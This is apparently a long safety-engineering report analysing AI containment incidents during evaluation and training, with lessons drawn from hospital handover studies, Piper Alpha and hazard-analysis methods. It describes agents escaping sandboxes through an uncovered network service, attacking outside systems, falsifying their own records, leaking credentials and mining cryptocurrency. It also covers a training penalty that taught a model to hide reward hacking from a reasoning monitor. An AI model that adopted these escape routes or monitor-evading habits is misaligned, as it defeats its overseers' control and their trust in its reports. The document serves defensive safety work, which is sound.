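All three organisations acknowledge that they lacked monitoring, but every faulty handover in the table is inferred. One possible explanation is that a company can more easily admit to a missing monitor, which it can install, than to a communication failure between its teams. Faulty handovers are also easy to find in hindsight, because somebody nearly always knew something relevant. The OpenAI case is the strongest of the three because the company itself reports who knew about the message board and who did not, while the AISI case only raises a question for an investigator to ask.

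Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the cases involved different failures but had one in common: "they weren't being monitored". He included a similar incident at Meta, where a testing error connected a model to the internet and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company. The table supports his point, but better monitoring would not have been enough in every case. OpenAI's responders received an alert in June and let the run continue, and Anthropic's later monitors of written reasoning would have accepted Mythos 5's account of its surroundings. Monitors that block an action before it takes effect worked better, and reliably caught the behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

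The Mythos 5 case also shows how one false statement can defeat several safeguards. Anthropic's staff believed the network was closed and said so in the prompt. The model used the idea of a simulation to justify its actions, and its reasoning then misled a monitor. The staff, the model and the monitor were therefore not independent protections. A firewall log would have been a better check, because it records traffic regardless of what anyone believes.

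### Errors that distort the result

A setup error can also make a test misleading even when the model stays contained. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no deliberately planted way in, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. However, a setup error had given the models more initial access than AISI intended.

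In the weekend test, this would fall under H-3, the hazard that the recorded result misstates what the model can do. The result stands unless the models' route through the network relied on the extra access. In that case, the test was easier than intended, and the result may overstate what the models could do from the planned starting point. Repeating some runs with the correct setup would be the most direct way to find out, and an analyst would also want to know whether GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage. The answer affects decisions outside AISI, which says the result supports OpenAI's rating of both models' cyber capabilities as "Critical". AISI disclosed the error, which at least allowed readers to take it into account.

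AISI's misconfigured prompts in July could have had the opposite effect. If a prompt wrongly makes a task appear to have no permitted solution, the agent may stop looking for one, and its score would understate its ability. Checking the agent's starting access and instructions before each run would guard against both errors.

The ExploitGym runs had a similar problem. OpenAI's scoring program did not check how an agent had obtained a flag, so METR believes that agents could have passed by submitting flags they had worked out without doing the task. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the examples it saw were small tests. The true share is probably higher, because METR's automated search missed some known cases. An evaluator who relied on the score and the agent's own record could therefore have credited an agent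 with a task it had not done.

### The limits of case reports

The on-call staff did not know, as readers now do, what would happen two weeks after the alert of 27 June. To judge their advice fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts they had handled that month and how many had been harmless. OpenAI seems undecided about the early signals. It writes in the technical report that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the article it published the same day it writes "should have".

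The independent evidence also covers the agents much better than OpenAI's employees, and outsiders still depend mainly on OpenAI to learn what those employees knew and why they acted as they did. METR could read about 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI set the dates under investigation and excluded its safeguards and its own response from the scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, although METR says no important redaction went unmentioned. METR's staff were aware that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

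METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators, who could therefore ask the people involved what they believed at the time. CAST requires this information, which cannot be obtained from a transcript.

Organisations also choose which cases to publish. According to Booth, California's and New York's laws require disclosure only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose this one, although Hugging Face had already reported the attack publicly and to the police. Anthropic found its cases after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. A developer that never searches its records will have nothing to report, and may appear safer than one that searches. The Decoder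 reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so the published cases are a small and probably unrepresentative selection.

These case reports also can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI found 10 in 122, or about one in 12. The second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, but the two rates don't show how much more dangerous AISI's tests were, because every AISI run had internet access and Anthropic's figure doesn't show how many of its runs did.

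Nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5 led to unsanctioned actions, against one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Even these figures are hard to generalise, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so a single agent's decision may account for several of the nine.

AISI has started looking for similar cases it may have missed and has scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically. To estimate how often a connected test leads to harm, companies would also have to record connected tests without incidents, including which model ran, for how long, and what it could reach.

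## Case reports: errors and containment failures during training

Mythos 5 was unchanged when AISI ended its runs on 28 July, because a capability test doesn't alter a model's weights. Evaluators can therefore correct the prompt, close the network and repeat the test. During training, however, the weights change continually, and repairing a faulty set-up doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it. In September and October 2026, OpenAI and Google each described an error made during training.

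### How training hazards differ from test hazards

Rare events become likely over a long training run. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent escapes its sandbox in one of every 10,000 task attempts. An evaluation of 500 attempts would have about a 5% chance of including an escape. A training run of a million attempts would include about 100, even if the model learned nothing from them.

The model learns from its escapes. Reinforcement learning algorithms commonly compare each attempt's score with the average for the same task, and reinforce the behaviour in attempts that score above it. If the average is 0.2 and the agent that escaped scores 1, the algorithm reinforces everything that agent did, including its escape, with a weight of 0.8. Escapes that improve the score therefore become more frequent as the run continues.

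Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour involved in the Hugging Face break-in. In one run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. Anyone watching only the average score could have mistaken this for ordinary progress.

A model can also earn a high score for the wrong reason. In a well-known example, a program that was supposed to collect a coin learned to run to the right, because the coin was always at that end. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for a similar effect in OpenAI's model o3. They took versions from different stages of one training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing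 and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. A hazard analysis that is correct in the first week of training may therefore be wrong by the fifth, even if nobody has changed a setting.

Staff change settings during a run, and any change can invalidate an assumption in the original analysis. After its own incidents, Anthropic froze the configuration of some reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. A freeze prevents new mistakes but can delay repairs, so a developer that imposes one needs a quick way to approve urgent fixes.

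A run can also affect later models, because developers may start a new run from an earlier model's weights or train on text that the earlier model wrote. Agents also leave material behind on the machines. Axios describes a test in which an OpenAI model found signing-key material left over from earlier agents' activity and used it to create a new administrator credential. After stopping a faulty run, the developer still has to decide which saved weights and data to keep, and check what the agents left on its systems.

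### Google's misapplied penalty

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning works best if the model has no incentive to leave things out. In one of Google's training runs, an error created such an incentive. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that the company accidentally applied a shortcut-taking penalty to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

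Penalizing a model for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning is risky. Suppose an honest failure scores 0, a successful shortcut scores 1, and mentioning the shortcut subtracts 0.3. A model that takes the shortcut openly scores 0.7, and one that takes it silently scores 1. Both score higher than the honest failure, so training encourages shortcuts, especially silent ones.

The results of the actual run fit this pattern. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

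If a sample from the start of training contained 100 shortcuts, the model would have mentioned 89 and left 11 unmentioned. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the suspicious features, a sample of the same size from the end of training would contain 126, with 80 mentioned and 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only about 10%. Hacking-related terms fell much more, and the model may have been discussing each shortcut more briefly or in less obvious words. Someone who relied on the word count would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing.

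In STPA terms, the unsafe control action is giving a wrong score, because the penalty covers the model's reasoning as well as its work. The model then mentions fewer of its shortcuts, which is also what researchers would see if the penalty had stopped the cheating. They could conclude that the model is more honest than it is, and might then reduce their checks or use it for work that requires trust. This outcome is hypothetical; Google examined the solutions as well as the reasoning and reported the discrepancy.

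In a comparison run where Google no longer exposed the reasoning to the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This strengthens the case that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. Still, two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model. The 36.4% figure may also be too low, because Google could have missed some shortcuts that the model did not mention.

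A planner could easily guard against this error by listing each scoring program's inputs and confirming, before the run starts, that the model's reasoning is not among them. The person who maintains the scoring program would be responsible for this requirement. Staff should also count the shortcuts in finished work and compare that count with the number of shortcuts the model mentions. If the two counts start to diverge, staff should pause the run and find out why. Dragan and Popa give the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

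### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning in response to the Hugging Face incident, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and announced better-isolated sandboxes, tighter restrictions on internet access and more monitoring. Although the break-in happened during an evaluation, pausing training was reasonable if training had helped produce the behaviour.

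On 20 September, an agent got past the network restrictions of another training environment. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) explains that the agent was an internal research model working on a search task, and that its traffic was supposed to go to a stored copy of the web. The agent used its built-in search tool, then tried and failed to reach a search engine directly. It then got out through a supporting network service that the restrictions did not fully cover, and consulted a public chatbot. OpenAI judged the incident less severe than its earlier ones.

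The company's incident report, as the press summarised it, allows a comparison of what each control was meant to do and what it did.

| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Keep traffic inside the stored copy of the web | The direct attempt to reach a search engine failed, but a different route worked. |
| Alert a person | The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it 3 minutes later. |
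| Stop the run automatically | The run did not stop. |
| Stop the run by hand | Somebody stopped it about two and a half hours later. |
| Pause other work on the most capable models | OpenAI decided on this afterwards and announced it on 25 September. |

Under the timing condition, the total delay was up to 168 minutes (15 + 3 + 150). Detection and acknowledgement took 18 of those minutes, so almost 90% of the delay came after a person knew about the alert. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run continued for about two hours beyond the limit.

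Detection was much faster than in the summer, when OpenAI took about eight weeks to get from the first signs to the Hugging Face break-in. In September, the monitor needed at most 15 minutes, and the weak part of the response was now stopping the run.

An investigator using CAST would ask what the person who acknowledged the alert believed during those two and a half hours. She may have assumed that the automatic stop had worked, in which case she needed a confirmation signal. She may instead have been trying to rule out a false alarm, or waiting for someone with the authority to stop an expensive run, and a confirmation signal would not have helped in either case. The first explanation resembles the paused weekend test that the scheduler restarted, but all three are guesses.

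The failed attempt to reach a search engine could also have served as a warning. If the environment had suspended the agent then, the agent would not have found the other route. On a search task, however, agents may often request forbidden addresses for innocent reasons, so suspending one agent until somebody has looked at its record would disrupt training much less than stopping the whole run each time.

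#### What the safety case left out

According to IANS, OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The first assumption was false, and although monitoring did catch the breach, the run continued for hours. Detecting a breach limits the harm only if someone or something then stops the model. The safety case therefore also needed a claim that the run would stop within a stated time of an alert, and a rehearsal to support that claim.

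In a rehearsal, staff would trigger a harmless false breach and time how long the run took to stop. They should use the actual training system, since a stop that works on a small test system may fail on the many machines of a real run. They should also rehearse a failure of the automatic stop, to see whether the person on duty notices and can stop the run herself.

#### Why stopping the run was not enough

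OpenAI has since blocked the route at two independent layers. It paused training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and done more red-teaming. ChatGPT and the public API stayed available. The wider pause made sense because any other run that relied on the same restrictions might have had the same gap.

OpenAI will not resume the affected run, but plans to start a new one with additional measures to keep the model to its task. According to OpenAI, the reward already penalised escapes of this kind, but the penalty was evidently not enough to prevent this one. Google's case suggests that a penalty may also lead training to favour undetected escapes if it applies only to those the monitor detects, because undetected escapes then earn a better score. There is no evidence that this happened in OpenAI's run.

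Restoring a copy of the model saved before 20 September would have been cheaper than starting again. But restoring the copy from the day before would have removed only what the model learned from this escape. If the model had gradually started looking for ways around restrictions over the preceding weeks, that copy would have the same tendency, and nobody could easily say how far back to go. In the invented run with the speed bonus, the staff knew exactly when the reward had changed and therefore which copy to restore.

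### Other accounts from training and research

Another case involved an experimental agent called ROME, which its developers were training to carry out computer tasks. The news item *AI Agent Escaped Its Sandbox, Opened SSH Tunnels, and Mined Crypto* reports that the agent probed internal systems, opened a hidden connection to an external server, and used the chips meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. This account is second-hand and deserves less weight than OpenAI's or Google's own reports.

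It does suggest adding misuse of the developer's own computing power to the losses listed for the weekend test. Mining could be hard to notice on a chip-usage display, since training also keeps the chips busy. The hidden connection should be easier to find than the mining, as long as someone checks the firewall log.

In September, OpenAI also disclosed that an internal model had published a researcher's access token for GitHub, a platform for storing software, in a public repository. TechSpot reports that the model was trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. An access token works like a password, so even after stopping the model, someone has to cancel the token and check whether anybody has used it. The simplest precaution is to give the agent its own token that works only for its task and expires when the task ends.

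When OpenAI had models attack and defend in a simulated environment, one by-product was text that makes an agent copy it into its own output. The next agent to read that output copies the text too, much like a computer worm spreading. The agents' tools were simulated, and OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulation. But developers often give saved transcripts to other models to review, score or learn from. Such text could spread through these transcripts even if the original run was well isolated, so staff should check transcripts before another agent reads them.

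Few cases from training are public so far, partly because nobody has settled what a developer should disclose. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that neither it nor the wider AI community has a clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears during training. A developer that has published no such cases may have had none, not have looked, or have decided that they didn't need reporting.

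A useful standard would require developers to report both the share of training affected and the time taken to discover the error. An error that affects every task for one day of a six-week run touches about 2.4% of the training, if the work is spread evenly. So does an error that affects one task in 42 throughout the run. The model may learn a similar amount from each, but in the second case the staff missed the problem for six weeks, and they may have missed other errors for just as long. Developers should also state which later models used the affected weights or data.

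### The cases compared

The table compares the three best-documented cases. The columns on missing feedback and on who could have noticed are inferences from the published accounts. In the second row, the delay runs from the first signs that OpenAI's staff saw to the day they made the connection with Hugging Face.

| Case | What changed | Missing feedback | Who could have noticed | Delay | Lasting effect |
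|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's penalty | The score began to depend on the written reasoning. | A count of shortcuts that did not rely on the model mentioning them | Whoever maintained the scoring program | The effect grew over the whole run. | None in a production model |
| OpenAI's training before the Hugging Face break-in | Agents learned to probe their environment. | A regular look at how agents were earning their scores | Researchers reading samples, or the staff who saw messages in May | About eight weeks | The research model may have taken the habit into its evaluations. |
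| OpenAI's run of 20 September | An agent reached an outside service. | Confirmation that the run had stopped | The person who acknowledged the alert | Up to 168 minutes | OpenAI abandoned the run. |

The case with the shortest delay in the table had the most obvious consequence, since OpenAI abandoned the September run. It could do so because it knew what had happened and which model was involved. Other cases may be worse, because a developer that doesn't know its model has learned a bad habit will keep using the model.

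### What an analysis before the run could have found

Google's error is the easiest of the three to anticipate. An analyst who asks how a score could be assigned wrongly needs to know what the scoring program reads, and a colleague can check that in the code. The analyst needed to know only that a penalty on the reasoning gives the model an incentive to leave things out, and did not need to predict the rise to 36.4%.

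The failed stop was also foreseeable. The fourth step of STPA normally includes the scenario in which a run continues after the automatic stop should have ended it. The analysis would have justified rehearsing the stop, and a realistic rehearsal has a good chance of exposing any fault, including one like this that the analysis could not have identified.

The network route is a harder case. A control structure that showed every service available to the sandbox would have included the one the agent used, and the analyst could have asked what else could pass through it. But OpenAI had just reviewed its restrictions after a serious incident involving a different supporting service, and it still overlooked the gap. A diagram may show that a filter exists but not that it is incomplete. To find that out, someone has to test the filter, preferably someone who did not set it up.

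Reward hacking was already well known, so an analysis could have listed the possibility that agents would learn to probe their environment, but it could not have established in advance how strongly a particular model would develop the habit or when in the run. A planner can only schedule checks for it, for example by having someone who did not design the reward read a sample of the highest-scoring attempts each day. Those attempts are the best place to look because training reinforces them.

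Cheng notes that when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, nobody knew it had an unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its reasoning, because the benchmark for measuring that ability did not yet exist. An analyst working then could have recorded the assumption that the model does not control its reasoning well enough to mislead the monitor, but could not have tested it with that benchmark. Recording the assumption would still have been useful, because the developer would have known which safeguards to reconsider when the benchmark appeared.

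## Experiments and field studies on human judgement and handovers

The published accounts don't explain why OpenAI's run of 20 September continued for about two and a half hours after someone acknowledged the alert. One incident can't show whether such a lapse is typical. Hospital staff hand over patients every day, so researchers there can change the procedure and measure the effect on errors.

### Structured handovers in hospitals

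I-PASS is a fixed structure for handing patients from one doctor to the next. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor restates the main points. Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested it in nine North American hospitals that train children's doctors (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). They counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, then counted again for six months at the same time of year.

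A research nurse at each hospital searched patient records and staff reports for suspected errors. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | 23% lower |
| Harm caused by errors | 4.7 | 3.3 | 30% lower |
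| Harm not caused by errors | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |

The last row is a useful check because a better handover should not affect harm that nobody could have prevented. If the nurses had merely searched less thoroughly the second time, that figure would probably have fallen too. The handovers took no longer than before, at about two and a half minutes per patient.

The study had no comparison hospitals, but the nine hospitals started in three waves, which makes it less likely that an outside event explains the result. The nurses also knew which period they were working in. Error rates fell significantly at six hospitals but not at the other three, although the content of handovers improved at all nine. Much of the fall came from the two hospitals with the highest initial error rates. Without them, the rate fell 13%, from 17.3 to 15.1 per 100 admissions. Structured handovers probably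 prevent errors, but planners should not expect a 30% reduction in harm elsewhere.

Besides introducing a list of headings, the hospitals had doctors attend a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play, and senior staff watched their handovers and gave feedback. The researchers could not tell which parts mattered most, so a developer that copies only the headings is relying on a part of the programme that was not tested on its own.

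#### Later studies

*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) describes the programme's extension to 32 hospitals, most of them treating adults or children on general wards. Doctors in training reported 47% less harm from poor handovers, with major events falling from 1.7 to 0.9 per doctor per year. This is weaker evidence than the first study because the doctors knew about the new system, only 59% of the surveys came back, and several of the researchers hold equity in a company that sells I-PASS training. However, a separate team of statisticians did the analysis.

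In *A Surgical Handover System for Patient Physiology and Safety*, Ryan, Lynn and colleagues (2025) tested a different handover structure with surgical teams in two Dublin hospitals. Teams discussed the sickest patients first and ended with a summary by the receiving team. Junior doctors reported a handover-related safety problem on 19.7% of days before the change and 4.6% of days after it. The share of patients whose vital signs had improved after 24 hours rose from 20.0% to 26.8%, but deaths, transfers to intensive care and length of stay did not change.

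*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* reports similar results. It compared about 1,000 patients before the I-PASS intervention with about 1,000 after it and found no significant difference in readmissions, infections or several other complications, though 70% of the staff who answered a survey thought communication and safety had improved. Across these studies, the clearest gains are in what people say at the handover and in the errors closest to it. Serious outcomes depend on many other factors, and some are so rare that a study of 2,000 patients could easily miss a real effect.

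Another option is to have fewer handovers. *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, a review of studies in which one anaesthetist replaced another during an operation, found that these handovers were strongly associated with harm to patients. But all the studies were observational, and long or difficult operations may involve both more handovers and more complications. Fewer handovers would also mean longer shifts, and tired people make more mistakes. For a training run of several weeks, improving the handovers is more practical.

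### Piper Alpha: the valve that nobody mentioned

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, a maintenance team removed a relief valve from the standby pump for condensate, a flammable liquid, and closed the open pipe with a metal plate. According to SPE's *Process Safety*, the team had not finished the job when the day shift ended at 18:00. At the handover, the crews discussed other work on the pump, but according to CCPS's *Remembering Piper Alpha* (2013), nobody mentioned the valve. Nobody had recorded its removal in the control-room or maintenance logs either.

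The night crew later tried to start the pump. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* points out that they could not have seen the problem from the pump, because the valve belonged one level up. The maintenance team had not secured the plate, and Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that condensate had most likely leaked past it. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* gives the inquiry's estimate that as little as 30 kilograms, escaping over 30 seconds, could have caused the first explosion. The disaster killed 167 people.

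Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018) also describes severe defects in the platform's permit-to-work system, which required written authorisation for each maintenance job. The team had removed the valve, but a planned overhaul of the same pump had not begun. Anyone who knew only about the overhaul could reasonably have thought the pump was still usable.

The conversation, the logs and the permits were not independent safeguards, because all three relied on people to pass on the same fact. A lock that stopped the pump from starting without its valve would have worked even if everyone had forgotten. AI developers face a similar choice over temporary network connections. For Anthropic's misconfigured test network, an automatic check of the routes would have been more reliable than a better conversation with the contractor.

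The inquiry had to work from probabilities, since little physical evidence remained and none of the platform's senior managers survived. The handover also explains only how the disaster began. BTW Media notes that oil, and then gas from connected installations, fed the fires that overwhelmed the platform. Piper Alpha shows how an omission at a shift change can lead to catastrophe, but not how often that happens, because it is a single case.

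### Turning "human error" into questions

The night crew's decision to start the pump was reasonable given what they believed. STPA asks analysts to look for such beliefs, but its handbook gives little guidance on how people form them. Several researchers have tried to fill that gap. France (2017) developed an extension called Engineering for Humans, which Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten (2021), in *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations*, summarise as three questions:

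- How did the operator choose which action to perform?
- What does the operator know or believe about the system?
- How did the operator come to have that knowledge or those beliefs?

Phillips and colleagues applied them at a Dutch port, where lorry drivers ignored diversion signs and drove to closed terminals, blocking the road for others. The analysis produced more useful explanations than disobedience: a driver may not notice the sign, may expect the terminal to reopen soon, or may have heard that drivers who ignore the diversion get in first. A more visible sign would help only with the first. In all, the researchers identified 92 unsafe control actions and more than 400 scenarios, and proposed 29 measures.

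They had interviewed two representatives of the port's management but no drivers yet, so their explanations were informed guesses. A developer can avoid this weakness by asking its on-call engineers how they would respond to a particular alert, and why.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (Harrington, 2025) extended the approach to managers and organisations, with prompts for analysts with little training in human factors. One prompt describes a controller who knows an action is necessary but believes a colleague has already taken it. Others cover conflicting goals, overload and habits that no longer suit the system.

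Suppose an AI reviewer labels the transcripts from a training run each night, and an engineer approves them the next morning. She approves a transcript labelled "normal" in which the model altered its own tests. The prompts lead to several possible explanations, each with its own remedy.

| Question | Possible answer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| What did she think her job was? | To confirm the labels, not to look for problems herself | Have her read some transcripts before she sees the labels. |
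| What did she think "normal" meant? | That the transcript was safe, when the reviewer had checked only for network access | State on the label what the reviewer checked. |
| Why did she believe that? | The labels had been right for three weeks. | Include some transcripts with known problems. |
| What else did she have to do? | Read 400 transcripts and answer two alarms | Set a limit on each person's workload. |
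| What was she trying to achieve? | To finish by 09:00 so that the run could continue | Let the run wait, or have someone else decide. |

Harrington demonstrated her method on the regulation of home medical tests. A demonstration can show that the prompts help an analyst find scenarios, but not that they reduce accidents.

### Automation bias and alert fatigue

The engineer who trusted the labels showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Alert fatigue is the opposite problem, in which people stop taking warnings seriously because so many have been false. Harrington's summary of human factors research suggests how both arise. People who rarely find errors may skip a check to save time. They also tend to judge an event's likelihood by how often they have seen it, so they may doubt a warning of something rare unless other evidence supports it. Once they have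 settled on an explanation, a weak sign that it is wrong may not change their minds, which could also explain anchored review of AI-written code.

Training doesn't remove the incentive to ignore alarms. Suppose one alarm in 300 is real (an invented figure). An engineer who closes every alarm unread will be right 99.7% of the time and will finish sooner than a careful colleague. An engineer's overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging whether she would catch a real breach.

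How a developer combines human and machine review also matters. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 90% of problem transcripts, an engineer catches 80%, and their errors are independent. If both read everything and either can raise the alarm, together they catch 98% (1 − 0.1 × 0.2). If the engineer sees only what the AI has flagged, and can dismiss it, together they catch 72% (0.9 × 0.8), which is worse than either alone. A developer may well choose the second arrangement because it saves much of the reading, but should then at least give the engineer a random sample of the transcripts that the AI did not flag.

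Neither Harrington nor Phillips and colleagues measured how often people make such errors when they review AI-written code or long transcripts. A developer can measure this among its own staff by planting known problems. If an engineer finds 14 of 20, her measured detection rate is 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. Staff may start to assume that any strange transcript is a test, so the planted cases should require the same response as real ones.

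### When AI agents do the checking

AI agents now do some of this checking, and they can also leave a problem for somebody else. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

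Teams of agents usually made worse choices than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, programs built by teams caught a share of sepsis cases that was 59 percentage points lower than programs built by a single agent. The gap was only 1 to 5 points for the two least capable models. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how a single agent behaves, or from how the team did on a different task.

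The agents in teams tested the whole program less often, and less often noticed that it would harm patients. When they did notice, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility. Harrington describes the same pattern in a hospital's IT department, where everyone knows an update is needed and assumes someone else will install it.

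Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. The table shows each remedy's improvement in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, averaged over five Claude models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
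| Safety lead and document together | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The lead was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file to protect it. Naming a lead worked well on the sepsis task but helped little on the news task, and only the combination was fairly reliable on both. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety did not reliably close the gap either.

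The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, which is good evidence that the arrangements caused the differences. How they caused them is less certain. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task, where the result was not significant. The researchers also relied on another Claude model to identify these behaviours in the transcripts.

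None of these agents was monitoring a training run. But if a developer divides monitoring among several agents, with one reading network traffic and another reading scores, each could assume that the run as a whole is another agent's job. It would be sensible to make one agent or person responsible for the whole run. Permission to change any file would itself be a hazard during a run, so an AI lead should perhaps be able to pause the run but not alter it. The study did not test a lead with such limited powers.

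### From the ward to the training run

A six-week training run with two shift changes a day has 84 handovers, so staff can practise them even though frontier runs are rare and, unlike routine ward handovers, partly new to everyone involved. A colleague can observe some of the handovers and give feedback, as happened in the hospitals.

People omit important information unless something prompts them, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to engineers. Observers rated spoken handovers in the 32 hospitals before the programme began, and only 20% consistently covered all five I-PASS elements. In Dublin, the receiving team gave a summary at one of 25 meetings. These were trained professionals whose patients depended on them, and there is little reason to expect engineers to do better. A required structure with regular feedback should therefore improve what engineers pass on.

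The idea that this will prevent accidents during training is a guess, and the hospital figures can't be used to estimate how many it would prevent. Doctors also share a good idea of what a very sick patient looks like. In the third week of a new run, engineers may not know whether a sudden rise in the score is progress or cheating, so a heading such as "severity" may not prompt them to pass on the right information. Piper Alpha is a closer parallel here, because the crucial fact was that the plant was temporarily not in its normal state.

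The evidence applies even less directly to handovers between organisations. Starmer and colleagues studied doctors changing shifts on the same ward and caution that transfers between institutions need separate study. A contractor may deliver a test network to a developer only once, and the two may use words such as "closed" differently.

A developer can judge a new handover procedure by checking whether each note contains what it should and whether the incoming engineer has understood it. Counting missed problems would not work because there would be too few of them. If one handover in 100 led to a missed problem, a run with 84 handovers would have fewer than one missed problem on average, which is too few to show whether the procedure had halved the rate.

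### A handover note for a run in progress

The note below combines the I-PASS elements with items that the other evidence suggests. The examples come from the invented training run with the speed bonus.

| Item | Example | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| How worried to be | "Watch closely. Nobody has read samples since the reward changed." | I-PASS starts with severity, and the Dublin teams discussed the sickest patients first. |
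| Differences from the normal set-up | "Connection to the package server open until 21:00. Ana will close it." | At Piper Alpha, nobody passed on the missing valve. |
| Recent changes, and signs that they were wrong | "Speed bonus added at 15:00. Altered test files would mean a loophole." | The next engineer needs a reason to doubt the expected explanation. |
| Alarms closed, with the evidence | "18:10, unusual file changes. Ben's script made them; I checked the log." | A bare "false alarm" passes on a belief that may be wrong. |
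| What the monitors would miss | "The score alarm reacts only to a fall." | People may take silence as a sign of safety. |
| Work still to do | "Night engineer to read 20 samples by 22:00." | Shared tasks easily go undone. |
| When to stop | "If the model alters test files, pause the run. No approval needed." | I-PASS includes contingency plans. |
| Summary by the incoming engineer | "The new reward is my main worry, and I'll pause if the tests change." | It shows what she has understood. |

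The monitoring system should fill in the parts of the handover note it can measure, such as open connections and disabled alarms, because the day engineer may have forgotten them. The day engineer should write the reasons, since only she knows why she closed an alarm. The incoming engineer should also summarize the note in her own words, because reading it aloud would show only that she had received it.

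The hospital studies support the general structure, but no trial has tested this particular note. A developer could rehearse using it before the run by leaving a harmless connection open on a practice system and having one engineer hand over to another. An hour later, the developer could trigger an alarm about outgoing traffic and see whether the second engineer knows about the connection and whether she stops the run without first asking for permission.

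## Comparisons of hazard-analysis methods: what they find, miss and cost

A full hazard analysis can take a team weeks, while a developer can rehearse a handover in an afternoon. Instead of STPA, the planner of the weekend test could use FMEA, draw a fault tree, or ask experienced colleagues what worries them. STPA is worth the extra time only if it finds hazards that these quicker methods miss.

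### The same system analysed twice

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied FMEA to a car's forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. It compared the results with an earlier STPA of the same system and concluded that the two methods "deliver similar analysis results".

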